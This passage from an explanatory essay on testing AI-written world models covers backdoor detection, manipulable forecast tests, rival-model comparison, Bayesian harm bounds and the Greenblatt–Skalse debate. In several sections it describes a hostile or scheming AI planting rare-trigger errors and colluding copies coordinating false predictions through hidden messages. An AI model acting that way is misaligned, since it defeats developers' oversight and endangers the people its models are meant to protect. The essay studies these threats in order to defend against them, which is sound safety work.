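Defence is possible only because the trigger is random. Suppose every allowed function outputs yes on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger beforehand could choose an honest function that outputs yes only on the trigger, and a backdoored function that outputs yes only on some other input. In both cases the defender would almost always see a function with a single yes and an input on which it outputs no, and so could not tell the two cases apart.

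Whether a defender with unlimited computing power can win depends on how flexible the allowed functions are. The standard measure of this flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the allowed functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. It also determines roughly how many examples a learner needs. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

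In their defence, the defender runs the suspect function on a random sample of inputs, learns a new function from the outputs, and runs the new function on the input in question. If the sample is small enough, it probably misses the inputs where the backdoored function is wrong, so the new function tends to give the answer a function without the backdoor would give. The defender repeats this many times and flags the input if most of the new functions disagree with the suspect one on it. Their proof's bound implies that the defender wins more than 99.8% of games when the VC dimension is 100 and ε is one in a million.

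A smaller ε helps the defender in this game, even though rarer errors are harder to catch in passive testing. A simple function has to be strange to be wrong in only a few places, and relearning removes the strangeness. The defender's advantage shrinks as the functions become more flexible. With a VC dimension of one million, the same bound guarantees a 99% success rate only if ε is below about one in 1.5 billion.

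Relearning may also take too long to be practical. Christiano and colleagues show that if a computer can learn a class of functions efficiently, it can also defend that class efficiently. But they prove that there is no efficient defence for general circuits, which can represent any computation of limited length. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique that scrambles programs so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two programs with the same behaviour was scrambled. The backdoored circuit is wrong on a single input, and even when given that input, an efficient defender can hardly do better than guess whether the circuit is wrong on it.

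Decision trees are a more hopeful case. A decision tree puts each input through a series of yes-or-no questions that ends at a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a random input reaches a particular leaf 20 questions down about once in a million times. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must therefore involve a deep leaf, in either the honest tree or the backdoored one. Random inputs seldom get that deep in an honest tree of moderate size. With 1,000 leaves, fewer than one input in 2,000 needs more than 20 questions, so the defender can count the questions and flag the input if there are too many. This takes no longer than using the tree once.

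This defence looks at how the function reaches its answer, and a similar one for ordinary code would be useful. Christiano and colleagues describe one obstacle, found by Thomas Read. A critic might search for the parts of a program that are almost never active, which should include any rule for a rare trigger. But Read found a logical formula that differs from an honest one on a single input, even though every part of it is regularly active on random inputs. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form exposes the rare rule, but the critic has to find that form first.

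### Whether the results carry over to world models

These theorems concern classifiers that answer yes or no. A world model does more than that, but it works as such a classifier when someone uses it to predict whether a given DNA order will lead to harm. A world model written in unrestricted code can therefore contain any backdoor that a classifier can.

The proof about circuits does not show that a false model of biology could escape detection. In that proof, the attacker chooses both the honest function and the backdoored one, and picks an honest function whose answers look random, so nobody could say what the right answer on the trigger should be. The author of a world model cannot choose how toxins work, and a biologist may know the right answer whatever the model predicts. Testers can also observe the real world, whereas the defender in the proof can only run the suspect function. The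 proof is best read as a warning that no general method of inspecting code will find every planted error.

The positive results are also hard to apply, because they depend on a random trigger and a hostile author would choose its own. Christiano and colleagues studied the game as an analogy for an AI that cooperates during training and stops cooperating afterwards, and they say the analogy fails because the game's trigger is random.

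A defender who wins the game by recognising triggers can refuse, case by case, to rely on the model. Unlike a passed test, this does not show developers in advance that the model is safe.

### Removing an error without finding it

In some cases developers can remove the effect of a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. In their setting, nature determines the right answers, and the attacker chooses both the suspect model and the input on which it will be wrong. This setting is closer to a hostile author's position than a game with a random trigger is.

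An earlier defence, which Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analysed in 2022, averages the model's answers over inputs close to the one being checked. It works only if the error covers a smaller area than the averaging. An author who makes the model wrong about a whole family of similar DNA sequences would defeat it, because the nearby answers would be wrong too.

The 2024 method uses distant inputs instead. Suppose the true relationship is linear, so that the quantity changes at a constant rate along any straight line through the space of inputs. To get an answer for a suspect input, the defender picks two other inputs on a straight line with it and extrapolates from the model's answers for those two. The defender chooses them so that each, taken separately, looks like an ordinary random input. The author therefore cannot spoil many of these answers without also making the model wrong on many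 ordinary inputs. The defender repeats this with different lines and takes the median, so a few bad answers do not matter.

This method gives prediction checks a new use. It requires the model to be accurate on most ordinary inputs, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that the defender can confirm this with a modest random sample. A test on random observations cannot show that a model has no confined error, but here it only has to show that such errors are rare, because the calculation can correct for rare errors.

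The method loses precision. In the basic version, a model with n input variables has to be 20n times more accurate on ordinary inputs than the final answer needs to be. With 50 variables, an answer accurate to within one degree requires ordinary predictions accurate to within a thousandth of a degree. Similar methods exist for polynomial curves, but the loss of precision grows rapidly with the polynomial's degree. For yes-or-no functions, a related method produces a complete clean model for some classes, including shallow decision trees.

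All of these methods assume that the truth has a simple form over the whole range of inputs. That may be reasonable for the temperature of a machine under moderate load, but it is unlikely for the effects of a protein on human cells. If the assumption is wrong, the method can make a good model worse. Suppose a seal in the machine melts at a certain temperature and the model correctly predicts a sudden failure there. The defender's calculation would wrongly replace that prediction with a value extrapolated from cooler conditions. Developers therefore need independent evidence that the real system has no such threshold, which may be scarce for conditions that nobody has observed.

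## Whether comparing rival models makes the test harder to game

A hostile author can pass a test by confining a model's errors to situations that nobody observes. Economists and statisticians have found that a forecaster who knows nothing about a subject can also pass many tests, even on events that everyone observes, by choosing forecasts at random with the right odds. This strategy often fails when the tester can also consult a well-informed rival forecaster, so developers may learn more by comparing two world models than by testing one alone.

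### How to pass a test without knowing anything

Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, describe a tester, Alice, and a self-declared expert, Bob. Each day brings one of two outcomes, such as rain or no rain. Before any data arrive, Bob gives Alice a theory, which states the probability of rain on each day after every possible history of the weather. A test is a rule that accepts or rejects each theory for each possible record. Two properties matter:

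- A test *passes the truth* if, whatever process generates the weather, the test will probably accept a theory that describes that process correctly.
- A test is *manipulable* if Bob can pick a theory at random, using odds that depend only on the test, and be nearly sure of passing whatever the weather does.

A test that usually passes a correct model can also usually pass a model whose author knows nothing about the system. Suppose a machine can fail in ten ways, and the developers will observe one failure. The author's model gives a probability for each way, and the developers reject the model if the machine fails in the way that the model gives the lowest probability. If the model is correct, that failure has at most a 10% chance of happening, so the model passes at least 90% of the time. An author who knows nothing about the machine can pick one of the ten ways at random and give it the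 lowest probability. However the machine fails, there is a 10% chance that the author picked that way, so this author also passes 90% of the time.

The best-known test of forecasters is *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain, about 20% of the days when they forecast 20%, and so on. Correct forecasts eventually pass this test. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that anyone can pass it by randomising their forecasts, whatever the weather. Hart (2022) recounts in *Calibrated Forecasts* that Foster and Vohra received many rejections saying the result "cannot be true", and that publication came seven years after the technical report.

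The forecaster has to randomise, because an opponent who controlled the weather could defeat any fixed rule. The opponent would make it rain whenever the rule gave a forecast below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast would be wrong by at least 50 percentage points. If the forecaster randomises, the opponent cannot know today's forecast in advance. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to guarantee an expected calibration error of at most 1/N. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can therefore keep the expected calibration error to at most ten percentage points over 1,000 days, and at most one point over a million days.

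### Why so many tests are manipulable

Hart's proof uses the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann published in 1928. The same reasoning applies to many other tests:

1. Treat the test as a game. The author chooses a theory, an opponent called nature chooses the data, and the author wins if the theory passes.
2. Suppose the author knows the odds with which nature chooses the data. The author can submit those odds as the theory and, because the test passes the truth, will win, say, 95% of the time.
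3. The author therefore has a good reply to each strategy that nature could use.
4. According to the minimax theorem, if both players have finitely many options and may randomise, the author must also have one random strategy that wins 95% of the time against all of nature's strategies.
5. By using that strategy, the author can pass 95% of the time without knowing anything about nature.

The fourth step is surprising because, as Hart points out, this kind of reasoning is normally invalid. For example, every child has a mother, but nobody is the mother of all children.

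In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni generalized the argument by showing that if an informed forecaster is likely to pass a test, an ignorant one can be too. In 2008, Olszewski and Sandroni, and separately Eran Shmaya, extended this result to *prequential* tests with unlimited data. These tests, which include calibration, judge a theory only by the forecasts it makes for the observations that actually occur. Olszewski and Sandroni's 2009 paper extends the result to any test that, whenever it accepts a theory, does so after a finite number of observations, even if the test also examines what the theory would have predicted in other circumstances. This includes every test with a fixed deadline.

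Penalties for failing the test do not keep ignorant authors away. Suppose developers pay an author one unit for a model and fine the author ten units if it fails a test that a true model passes 95% of the time. An author who knows the truth expects to gain half a unit. An ignorant author who manipulates the test expects about the same, so the offer attracts both.

### What an ignorant author can and cannot get accepted

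A hostile author who hides an error has to guess which situations the testers will observe, but the author in these theorems only has to know the test, and can pass it on events the testers do observe. A good record therefore doesn't show that the author understands how the world works, which weakens the case for trusting the model in situations nobody has observed. Olszewski and Sandroni note that strategic forecasts can pass a test while staying far from the true probabilities.

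However, developers can limit the damage by accepting only models that support a safety proof. Suppose they require a model to put the chance of overheating in each test run below one in 1,000. If the machine actually overheats in one run in ten, the true theory is not among the models they allow. The second step of the argument then fails, because it guarantees that an ignorant author will pass only if the claim about overheating is true. If the claim is true, an ignorant author could still get a model accepted whose other predictions are worthless, including those about conditions outside the test.

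The theorems also have little bearing on a capable hostile author, because an AI that can already predict ordinary events correctly has no need to manipulate a test of those predictions. The results matter more when developers do not know whether an author is competent.

### Tests of a single forecaster that resist gaming

Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test that passes the truth and that no random strategy can be sure of passing. In the version for practical use, the test can reject a theory after finitely many observations, but its acceptance of a theory may never become final. Developers, however, have to accept a model before they can use it. Olszewski and Sandroni also claim only that an ignorant forecaster can fail their test, not that it probably will. For any finite list of ways the world might be, a strategic forecaster can still be almost certain of passing in all of them.

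Keeping the test secret gives Alice only limited protection. If she chooses a prequential test at random and Bob knows how likely she is to choose each one, he can still be confident of passing. But Bob has no strategy that passes every prequential test, so Alice gains something from secrecy if he cannot guess those probabilities.

Other researchers restrict the theories that Bob may submit. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2012) requires a theory from which someone could learn to predict future frequencies, as with the standard models in statistics. The forecaster must name a date by which the data will support a sharp prediction. The test passes an informed forecaster, and an ignorant one cannot manipulate it. The flexible date seems to be important, because *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) finds that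 with a fixed amount of data, an ignorant forecaster can manipulate any prequential test that passes the true theory, even when the order of outcomes does not matter in the theories allowed.

Testers can also drop the requirement that a forecaster who knows the truth must pass in every possible world. Stewart shows that effective testing is generally possible if informed forecasters are allowed to fail in worlds the tester considers very unlikely. To test a world model this way, the tester would need sensible beliefs about which worlds are likely, which is part of what the model was supposed to provide.

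Another limit is computing power. In a 2009 paper, Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra devised a prequential test that takes a lot of computation to manipulate. This helps against authors with modest computers, but it is less reassuring if the author is an AI with more computing power than its testers.

### Adding an informed rival

The calibration score alone cannot distinguish an expert from a cautious guesser. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated, and so is one who correctly gives 100% and 0% on alternate days. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) recommends the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, which also rewards a forecaster for telling wet days from dry ones. The guesser scores 0.25 and the expert scores 0. But if rain were as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, no forecaster could expect to do better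 than 0.25, so a tester who does not know how predictable the weather is cannot set a pass mark. The scores are more useful when there are two forecasters to compare.

Suppose that every morning a hidden coin toss decides whether the chance of rain is 90% or 10%. A forecaster who can't see the coin gives 50% every day. The weather alone looks exactly like the tosses of a fair coin, so a test that passes true forecasts must also pass this forecaster. A rival who can see the coin gives 90% or 10% accordingly. Each day the likelier outcome occurs, the evidence favours the rival by 1.8 to 1. Each day it doesn't, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 5 to 1. If the likelier outcome occurs on 18 of 20 days, the rival finishes ahead by about 1,600 to 1.

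*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) proves that a simple test can always identify which of two forecasters is informed, to any desired precision and within a fixed time, even if the tester has no prior knowledge of the true process. The paper also explains why the earlier theorems don't apply to two forecasters. With one forecaster, a lottery over several possible processes is equivalent to a single average process, which an ignorant forecaster can submit. A rival who knows which process the lottery selected can do better than the average.

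Their result requires that one of the forecasters be informed and that the forecasts differ enough. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) summarises it as showing that either the test identifies the informed forecaster or the ignorant one's forecasts are close to the informed one's. If the coin toss happens only once, at the start of the year, an ignorant forecaster who gives both possibilities equal weight will soon learn which chance applies. The informed rival's lead can then never exceed two to one.

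In 2008, Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed a related test called *cross-calibration*, which groups the days by both forecasts. In the hidden-coin example, it rained on about 90% of the days when the guesser gave 50% and the rival gave 90%, so the guesser fails. Kavaler and Smorodinsky report that an informed forecaster is certain to pass whatever the others do. When an informed forecaster is present, an ignorant one has a chance of passing only in a set of worlds that is small in a topological sense, though such worlds are not necessarily improbable.

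A model can win a comparison and still be wrong. In an example from Kavaler and Smorodinsky, a fair coin decides whether it rains each day, while one forecaster always gives a 60% chance of rain and the other always gives 10%. Both are wrong, but after ten days with five wet ones the evidence favours the 60% forecaster by about 135 to 1. Kavaler and Smorodinsky also prove that no test can always rank a correct forecaster above its rivals whatever strategies the rivals use. If the possible processes are limited to a particular set, such a test exists only if a tester is certain to be able to tell any two of them apart eventually from their records.

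A hostile author can write a world model that errs only when a particular trigger is present and otherwise makes the same predictions as an honest rival's model. Observations made without the trigger then never favour either model, so merely comparing their records does not help developers. To benefit from the rival model, developers have to use it to decide what to observe.

### Looking where the models disagree

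Two programs can be run side by side on millions of imagined situations, without waiting for any of them to occur.

Suppose model A supports a proof that a chemical tank will stay below 60 degrees, and another team has independently written model B. Model A is wrong about one combination of conditions, which occurs once in a million situations. Passive testers would need about three million observations for a 95% chance of seeing it. A critic can instead generate three million random situations, with the same frequencies as in the real tank, and run both models on each. At 1,000 situations a second, this takes 50 minutes. If model B is right about that combination, the critic has a 95% chance of finding at least one situation where the two models clearly disagree.

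In that situation, model A gives a 0.1% chance that the tank will exceed 60 degrees, and model B gives 90%. The engineers recreate the conditions in a spare tank with nobody nearby. If they were 99% sure of model A beforehand, one experiment is enough to change their minds:

| Result | Evidence from the experiment | Odds after the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The tank exceeds 60 degrees | 900 to 1 for model B | 9 to 1 for model B |
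| The tank stays below 60 degrees | 10 to 1 for model A | 989 to 1 for model A |

If the tank overheats again in a second trial, the odds for model B rise above 8,000 to 1. The engineers still don't know which rule in model A is wrong, or whether model B is right about anything else, but they know they cannot rely on the proof.

With a rival model, critics can search for flaws by simulating situations and checking where the two models disagree. A rare situation takes a long time to observe but may be easy to simulate, so the bound on passive testing, which counts real observations, no longer determines whether critics find a flaw. Critics also do not need to know the right answer in advance, because a disagreement shows that at least one model is wrong. The method still fails if the flaw appears only in response to a specific input that is hard to guess, since random simulation would be no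 more likely than random testing to produce that input.

Honestly written models also disagree, often about things that don't matter. If two such models differ noticeably in 1% of situations, the critic in this example will find about 30,000 disagreements, only about three of which involve the dangerous error. The critic can start with cases where model A supports the safety proof and model B predicts harm. This also lets the critic decide which predictions matter without understanding either model in detail. A hostile author of model B could still waste the testers' time with false alarms, though the testers would give less weight to each new alarm after earlier ones failed.

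### When nobody can run the experiment

Developers may not be able to observe the situation the models disagree about, as when one model predicts that an altered virus is harmless and another predicts that it is contagious. The disagreement can still be a reason not to act. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into a mathematical bound on the probability of harm.

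The candidate models are like a committee whose members have different theories of the world, one of which is correct. If the correct member is in the minority, a majority vote may approve a dangerous action. If the committee instead uses the highest probability of harm that any member gives, it can never underestimate the true risk. But a large committee would nearly always have someone who predicts disaster, so the method drops members whose theories the evidence has made implausible.

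The method weights the candidates by Bayes' rule. Each candidate's weight starts as its prior probability. After each observation, the method multiplies that weight by the probability the candidate assigned to what happened, then scales all the weights to add up to one. It ranks the candidates by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every candidate ranked above it. It estimates the risk as the highest probability of harm among the candidates it keeps.

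Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the true model's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the method always keeps the true model, so its estimate is never below the true risk. The proof relies on a result, much like Ville's theorem about likelihood ratios, that bad luck can make a true model look implausible but seldom very implausible. The observations need not be independent. For independent observations, they also give a simpler bound, which uses the candidate with the highest product of weight and probability of harm. That bound holds only after enough data, and the theorem does not give the amount.

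Suppose three models started with equal weight, and observations have since changed the weights:

| Model | Weight now | Probability that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.001% |
| B | 9.9% | 2% |
| C | 0.1% | 60% |

The weighted average is 0.26%, so developers who tolerate a 1% risk would allow the action. With α at 5%, the method keeps A and B, and the estimate rises to 2%. With α at 0.05%, it also keeps C, and the estimate is 60%. If one of the three models is true, the guarantee holds with a probability of about 85% when α is 5% and 99.85% when α is 0.05%. Developers who choose the stronger guarantee will refuse more actions.

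Comparing rival models is a good answer to a confined error when an honest rival exists. If the hostile model and the rival make the same predictions about ordinary events, their relative weights never change, however many of those events the testers observe. The observations therefore give no evidence that the hostile model is false, but also no reason to doubt the rival's warning. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar pair of theories, in which one predicts when harm occurs and the other predicts when someone records it. As long as the recording works, no evidence can distinguish the two, and with a small enough α the method keeps both.

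The same property causes excessive caution, because a theory that fits all the data but wrongly predicts that a harmless action would be disastrous will also keep its weight. The developers may then never be able to take that action. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem.

The experiment used a simulated agent that chose among ten options for up to 25 turns and learned from the rewards. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode. With α close to zero, the method rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom exploded and earned little. With α close to 1, the agent exploded often, and the method usually underestimated the danger of actions with a true 50% chance of harm. The bound behaved as the theory predicts, but at intermediate settings the method did only about as well as a weighted average. Sometimes the agent earned less and exploded more often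 than with the average, and sometimes it earned more and exploded less often.

### Whether the truth is among the candidates

All of this depends on the true model being one of the candidates and having a prior probability above zero. A small prior is also a problem. If the true model's prior is one in a million and δ is 1%, α has to be below one in 100 million, and some very implausible theories could then block an action.

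If none of the candidate models is true, Bengio and colleagues say that with independent data the weights will settle on the candidates closest to the truth. But closeness is measured over the distribution of the observations, so a model with an error in a very rare situation can count as extremely close. If a hostile author wrote all the candidates, even the most pessimistic one might call the dangerous action safe. A complete and correct model of the world is too much to expect, and Bengio and colleagues suggest working with partial explanations instead, much as people tell stories about what might go wrong before a risky decision.

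LawZero, a research organisation that Bengio founded, is trying to build a system along these lines. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe a generator that proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator that estimates how probable they are. The estimator is supposed to have no preferences about what happens in the world, so its training gives it no feedback about the consequences of its answers. The training data also record who made each claim. If the internet filled up with statements that the Earth is flat, the estimator should learn that many people say so without raising its estimate that the claim is true.

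The generator doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the estimator checks what it produces. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this with proof systems in which a limited but reliable verifier checks a powerful, unreliable prover. Prover-estimator debate also uses this approach. The check should protect developers from misleading hypotheses, but it gives less protection against omissions, since an estimator that receives only harmless explanations may never evaluate the dangerous one. The system is still being built, so there is no evidence yet on how often that would happen.

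### The exchange between Greenblatt and Skalse

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and Joar Skalse, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe framework, debated the value of Bayesian methods in an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. Skalse argued that many safety problems arise when a system faces a new situation and generalises in an unintended way. In his view, ordinary machine learning keeps only one hypothesis, whereas a Bayesian method tracks the alternatives that fit the data and should at least show when they disagree.

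Greenblatt doubted that this would help in practice. An *ensemble*, a set of neural networks trained separately on the same task, also provides several hypotheses. He asked why five models drawn by a Bayesian method would solve the problem if five networks in an ensemble do not. Using a million models might cover more possibilities, but developers who always deferred to the most cautious prediction among them would never do anything.

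Skalse replied that ensembles have not helped much in practice, and that models can agree on what matters while differing on everything else. Someone guessing the floor plan of a random building has less than a one in a million chance of being right, but can be almost certain that the building has a door. Models could likewise agree on many partial conclusions about safety. This is a reasonable reply to the worry about paralysis, but a confined error is the sort of detail on which models might differ.

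The main disagreement was about the prior. Greenblatt argued that if the prior resembles the habits of ordinary neural networks, the Bayesian candidates will include the same false patterns as an ensemble. He also argued that if a better prior exists, developers could train ordinary networks to follow it. Skalse agreed that with such a prior a Bayesian method would, in the limit, behave much like a large ensemble. But he thought it might still need less computing, come with proofs, handle very improbable events better or have a prior that people can read and change. He said nobody could tell whether these advantages were real without a concrete algorithm to analyse.

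Greenblatt has the stronger case on this point. Bayes' rule divides weight among the candidate models supplied, and it cannot add a missing one that predicts the danger. Unlike an ordinary ensemble, the bound from Bengio and colleagues provides a rule for how much evidence should be required to disregard a pessimistic candidate. But both the bound and an ordinary ensemble depend on at least one candidate being right about the novel situation.

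Skalse also pointed out that a situation may be new to an AI without being new to the world model. The rules of chess are much easier to learn than good play, and a model of the rules can be accurate in positions the playing program has never encountered. This applies when simple rules govern both the new situation and the old ones, but it is less helpful for a DNA sequence whose effects depend on biology that nobody has studied.

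### Shared blind spots

Two models written separately can still make the same mistake, because their authors may have learned from the same scientific papers, training data or simulators. If two models each miss 10% of dangers and their misses are independent, only 1% of dangers are missed by both. If half of each model's misses instead come from an error in a textbook that both authors used, and the rest are independent, about 5.3% of dangers are missed by both. Adding a third model that relies on the same textbook lowers the share missed by every model only to 5.0%, whereas with three independent models it would be 0.1%.

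Developers can measure part of this problem by running the models on known dangers and counting how often they fail together. If each model misses 10% of the dangers and both miss the same 5%, their failures are clearly not independent. Developers can then look for an author with a different background, such as a human team or an AI from another company with different training data. This check assumes that the models' failures overlap about as much on unknown dangers. That is doubtful where the whole scientific literature is wrong or incomplete, because every author would share the same errors and gaps.

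### Collusion between authors

If the same hostile AI writes both models, it can deliberately put the same false prediction in each, and neither comparing the models nor applying the Bayesian bound will reveal it. The AI could also make the models disagree about harmless matters so that they look independent.

Separate authors with the same aims face a coordination problem. Suppose there are ten dangerous situations and two authors each falsify one. If they choose different ones, each model is right where the other is wrong, and a critic who compares them will find both errors. If they choose at random without communicating, they match one time in ten, and three authors would all match one time in 100. Copies of the same AI may do much better than chance, because they reason in the same way and can guess each other's choices. Messages hidden in shared documents or earlier drafts would make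 matching easier still. Developers therefore have reason to use unrelated authors, prevent them from communicating, and reward each one for exposing errors in the others' models.

In his exchange with Skalse, Greenblatt worried that all the models might be *schemers*, AIs that pretend to cooperate while pursuing aims of their own, and would collude. He thought developers would have other good options if even a quarter of the models were not schemers. If ten AI authors are produced independently and each has a 25% chance of being honest, the probability that at least one is honest is 94%. But ten versions from one training process may all be honest or all be hostile, in which case the probability could be as low as 25%.

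Skalse answered that a world model isn't meant to be an agent, so the question of scheming should not arise for it. He thought the model was unlikely to scheme unless developers trained it on tasks that require agency, or to imitate something that might scheme. Both agreed that a guarantee would need some further property, such as interpretability. This defence applies better to the finished world model than to the AI that writes it. An AI that can write a model of human biology may well be an agent, and it could put a deliberate error in the program even if the program has no aims of its own.

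The theory of forecast testing helps only a little when every forecaster may be ignorant. A variant of cross-calibration prevents several ignorant forecasters from all manipulating the test at once, even if no informed forecaster is present, but it also rejects some informed forecasters. Because it still judges forecasts against outcomes, it cannot catch colluding authors whose models make the same false prediction about something nobody ever observes.

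## Whether the form of a model can rule out isolated errors

If every available model contains the same false prediction, comparing them won't expose it. Developers could instead accept only kinds of model in which an author cannot falsify one prediction without spoiling others that testers can check. Scientific laws often have this property. An author who changes the strength of gravity to make one satellite's orbit look safe also changes the predicted orbits of all the others. In an arbitrary program, the author can add a single line that changes only that satellite's prediction.

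### Two false models of a pressure vessel

Suppose a steel tank holds a poisonous gas, and a joint leaks if the tank's wall stretches by more than 1,100 parts per million. The wall stretches by 25 parts per million for each bar of pressure, so the joint leaks above 44 bar. The operators want to run the tank at 50 bar, but testers can safely test it only up to 30 bar.

A false model could make 50 bar look safe by overstating the steel's stiffness, so that it predicts the wall will stretch by only 20 parts per million per bar. Or it could have the right stiffness but include a false clause under which the wall stops stretching at 40 bar.

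| Pressure | Real stretch (parts per million) | Model with the wrong stiffness | Model with the false clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bar | 250 | 200 | 250 |
| 20 bar | 500 | 400 | 500 |
| 30 bar | 750 | 600 | 750 |
| 50 bar | 1,250 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Both models support the same false proof, but they differ in whether tests can refute them. At 10 bar, the model with the wrong stiffness is off by 50 parts per million, so testers can refute it if they can detect any gap of more than 5 parts per million. No test up to 30 bar can refute the model with the false clause.

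Suppose the developers accept only models in which the stretch is proportional to the pressure. An error that stays within 5 parts per million up to 30 bar can then reach only about 8 parts per million at 50 bar. The author needs an error of at least 150 parts per million at 50 bar to hide the leak, so no false model of this form can both pass the tests and support the proof.

This protection weakens quickly as the permitted form becomes more flexible. If the model may also include a pressure-squared term, the largest error that can pass the tests is about 41 parts per million at 50 bar. If it may include a pressure-cubed term as well, the largest error rises to about 192 parts per million, which is enough to hide the leak. These figures assume that the true law has one of the permitted forms. If it doesn't, even an honest author's model may be wrong above 30 bar.

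Limiting a model to a few general laws also doesn't rule out isolated errors if one of the constants matters only in a disaster. The tank's bursting pressure depends on the strength of the steel, but strength has no effect on how far the wall stretches at low pressure. If an author doubled the strength in the model, every reading up to 30 bar would still agree with it. Testers would have to know that the proof depends on this constant and measure it another way, for example by pulling a strip of the same steel until it breaks.

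### Short models and readable code

Limiting a model's length can discourage exceptions, but an exception can be very short. A rule that applies in one situation in a million needs about 20 yes-or-no conditions, if each is true half the time. In the most compact form, those conditions take 20 bits, less than three characters of ordinary text. To exclude such a rule by length alone, developers would need to know the length of the shortest honest model almost exactly. Exceptions are easier to restrict in decision trees, because a rule for a rare case has to sit deep in the tree, but ordinary code has no equivalent measure of depth.

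A short model helps mainly because people can read all of it. An engineer reading a ten-line model of the tank would ask why the wall stops stretching at 40 bar. Larger models could consist of modules that are each short enough to read. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building approximate models out of one another, as scientists treat a fluid as a collection of molecules and a molecule as a collection of atoms. But a thousand ten-line modules still make 10,000 lines, and auditors also have to check how the modules fit together.

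Readable code offers much more when the task is purely mathematical. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a method that took a neural network trained to add numbers and converted it into Python code. The researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones absent from the training data. Such a proof rules out isolated errors, but it relies on the definition of addition, which fixes the right answer for every input, and there is no such definition for how steel behaves at 50 bar.

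### Limits on where a model applies

An author can also state the conditions under which each part of a model is valid, and the verifier can require that the system never leaves them. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this for models based on physics, which they think is completely accurate in some domains. The specification would require the AI not to move the system outside those domains.

For the tank, testers could confirm the model up to 30 bar, and the verifier would have to prove that the pressure never goes higher. A false clause about pressures above 40 bar would then do no harm, even if nobody found it. However, the operators could not use the range from 30 to 44 bar, even though it is safe. The proof would also rely on a model of the pump and the relief valve, and that model would need testing too.

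A domain of validity is harder to define when many conditions matter. Suppose a model has 20 variables, and testers have tried high and low values of each. These values can be combined in more than a million ways, of which testers may have seen only a few thousand. An error that requires a heatwave, a failed generator and a blocked valve would lie inside the tested range of every variable, even if testers had never seen all three together. Developers can restrict the model to combinations that testers have observed, but this may forbid most of what they want the AI to do. Otherwise they need evidence that the variables do not interact.

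Where data are missing, a sound overapproximation can give a cautious limit instead of an exact prediction. Above 30 bar, the tank's model might include only an upper limit on the stretch that each further bar adds, set at twice the stretch per bar measured below 30. The verifier could then approve pressures up to 37 bar. Operators could use some of the untested range, and critics would have one explicit claim to dispute. But the proof fails if that claim is false. For example, if the steel begins to give way at 35 bar, the wall may stretch far more than twice as fast.

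Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a similar approach to modelling people, because they doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. The model would specify a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would have to show that the AI's action is safe for all of them. A hostile author gains nothing by adding behaviours to the set, but could leave out the one that leads to disaster.

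### Testing parts that cannot fail together in a test

When testers cannot stage a failure of a whole system, they can sometimes test its parts separately. Suppose the tank has a relief valve and an automatic shut-off, each of which fails once in 1,000 uses, and an explosion requires both to fail. If the failures are independent, both parts fail together once in a million uses. Testers would need about three million trials of the complete system for a 95% chance of seeing both fail, but only about 3,000 trials of each part to check its failure rate.

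The calculation is wrong if one cause can disable both parts. If ice accounts for 5% of each part's failures and always blocks both at once, they fail together about 51 times in a million uses. Separate tests would still show each part failing once in 1,000 uses, so they would not reveal the difference. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise multiply failure rates only when the failures are independent.

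The US, which last conducted a nuclear test explosion in September 1992, assesses its nuclear weapons in roughly this way. According to *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*, a report by the Russian state agency TASS, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a 2026 Senate hearing that the heads of the weapons laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command had again certified the stockpile as reliable based on non-explosive tests. Brandon Williams, who runs the National Nuclear Security Administration, said it carries out more than a thousand of these tests a year.

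The laboratories take warheads apart and inspect them, run experiments with plutonium that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, and use computer models to predict how the parts would work together. They can compare those models with records of earlier explosions. TASS puts the US total at 1,030. These records give the laboratories a large advantage over people testing a world model for an action that nobody has ever taken, who might have good data on each part but none on the whole.

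Even with those records, ageing can put the parts in conditions that the old tests did not cover. In 2026, the US was trying to speed up production of new pits, the plutonium cores of warheads. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, argue that the effort is a risky fix for a problem that elite scientists say does not exist. The most direct way to settle a disagreement among experts about an ageing part would be to explode a weapon that contains one, but the assessment programme is meant to avoid such tests.

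The stockpile case shows that a government will rely on component tests when the stakes are very high. It is weaker evidence that such tests give the right answer, because nobody has checked a certification against an explosion since 1992. The assessors also have no reason to think that the weapons' designers wanted to deceive them.

### Real thresholds and missing interactions

Developers cannot simply ban sudden changes from a model, because the world contains them. Steel stretches in proportion to the load up to a certain point and then gives way. A model without that threshold would be simple and would agree with every test at low loads, but it would be dangerously wrong at high loads.

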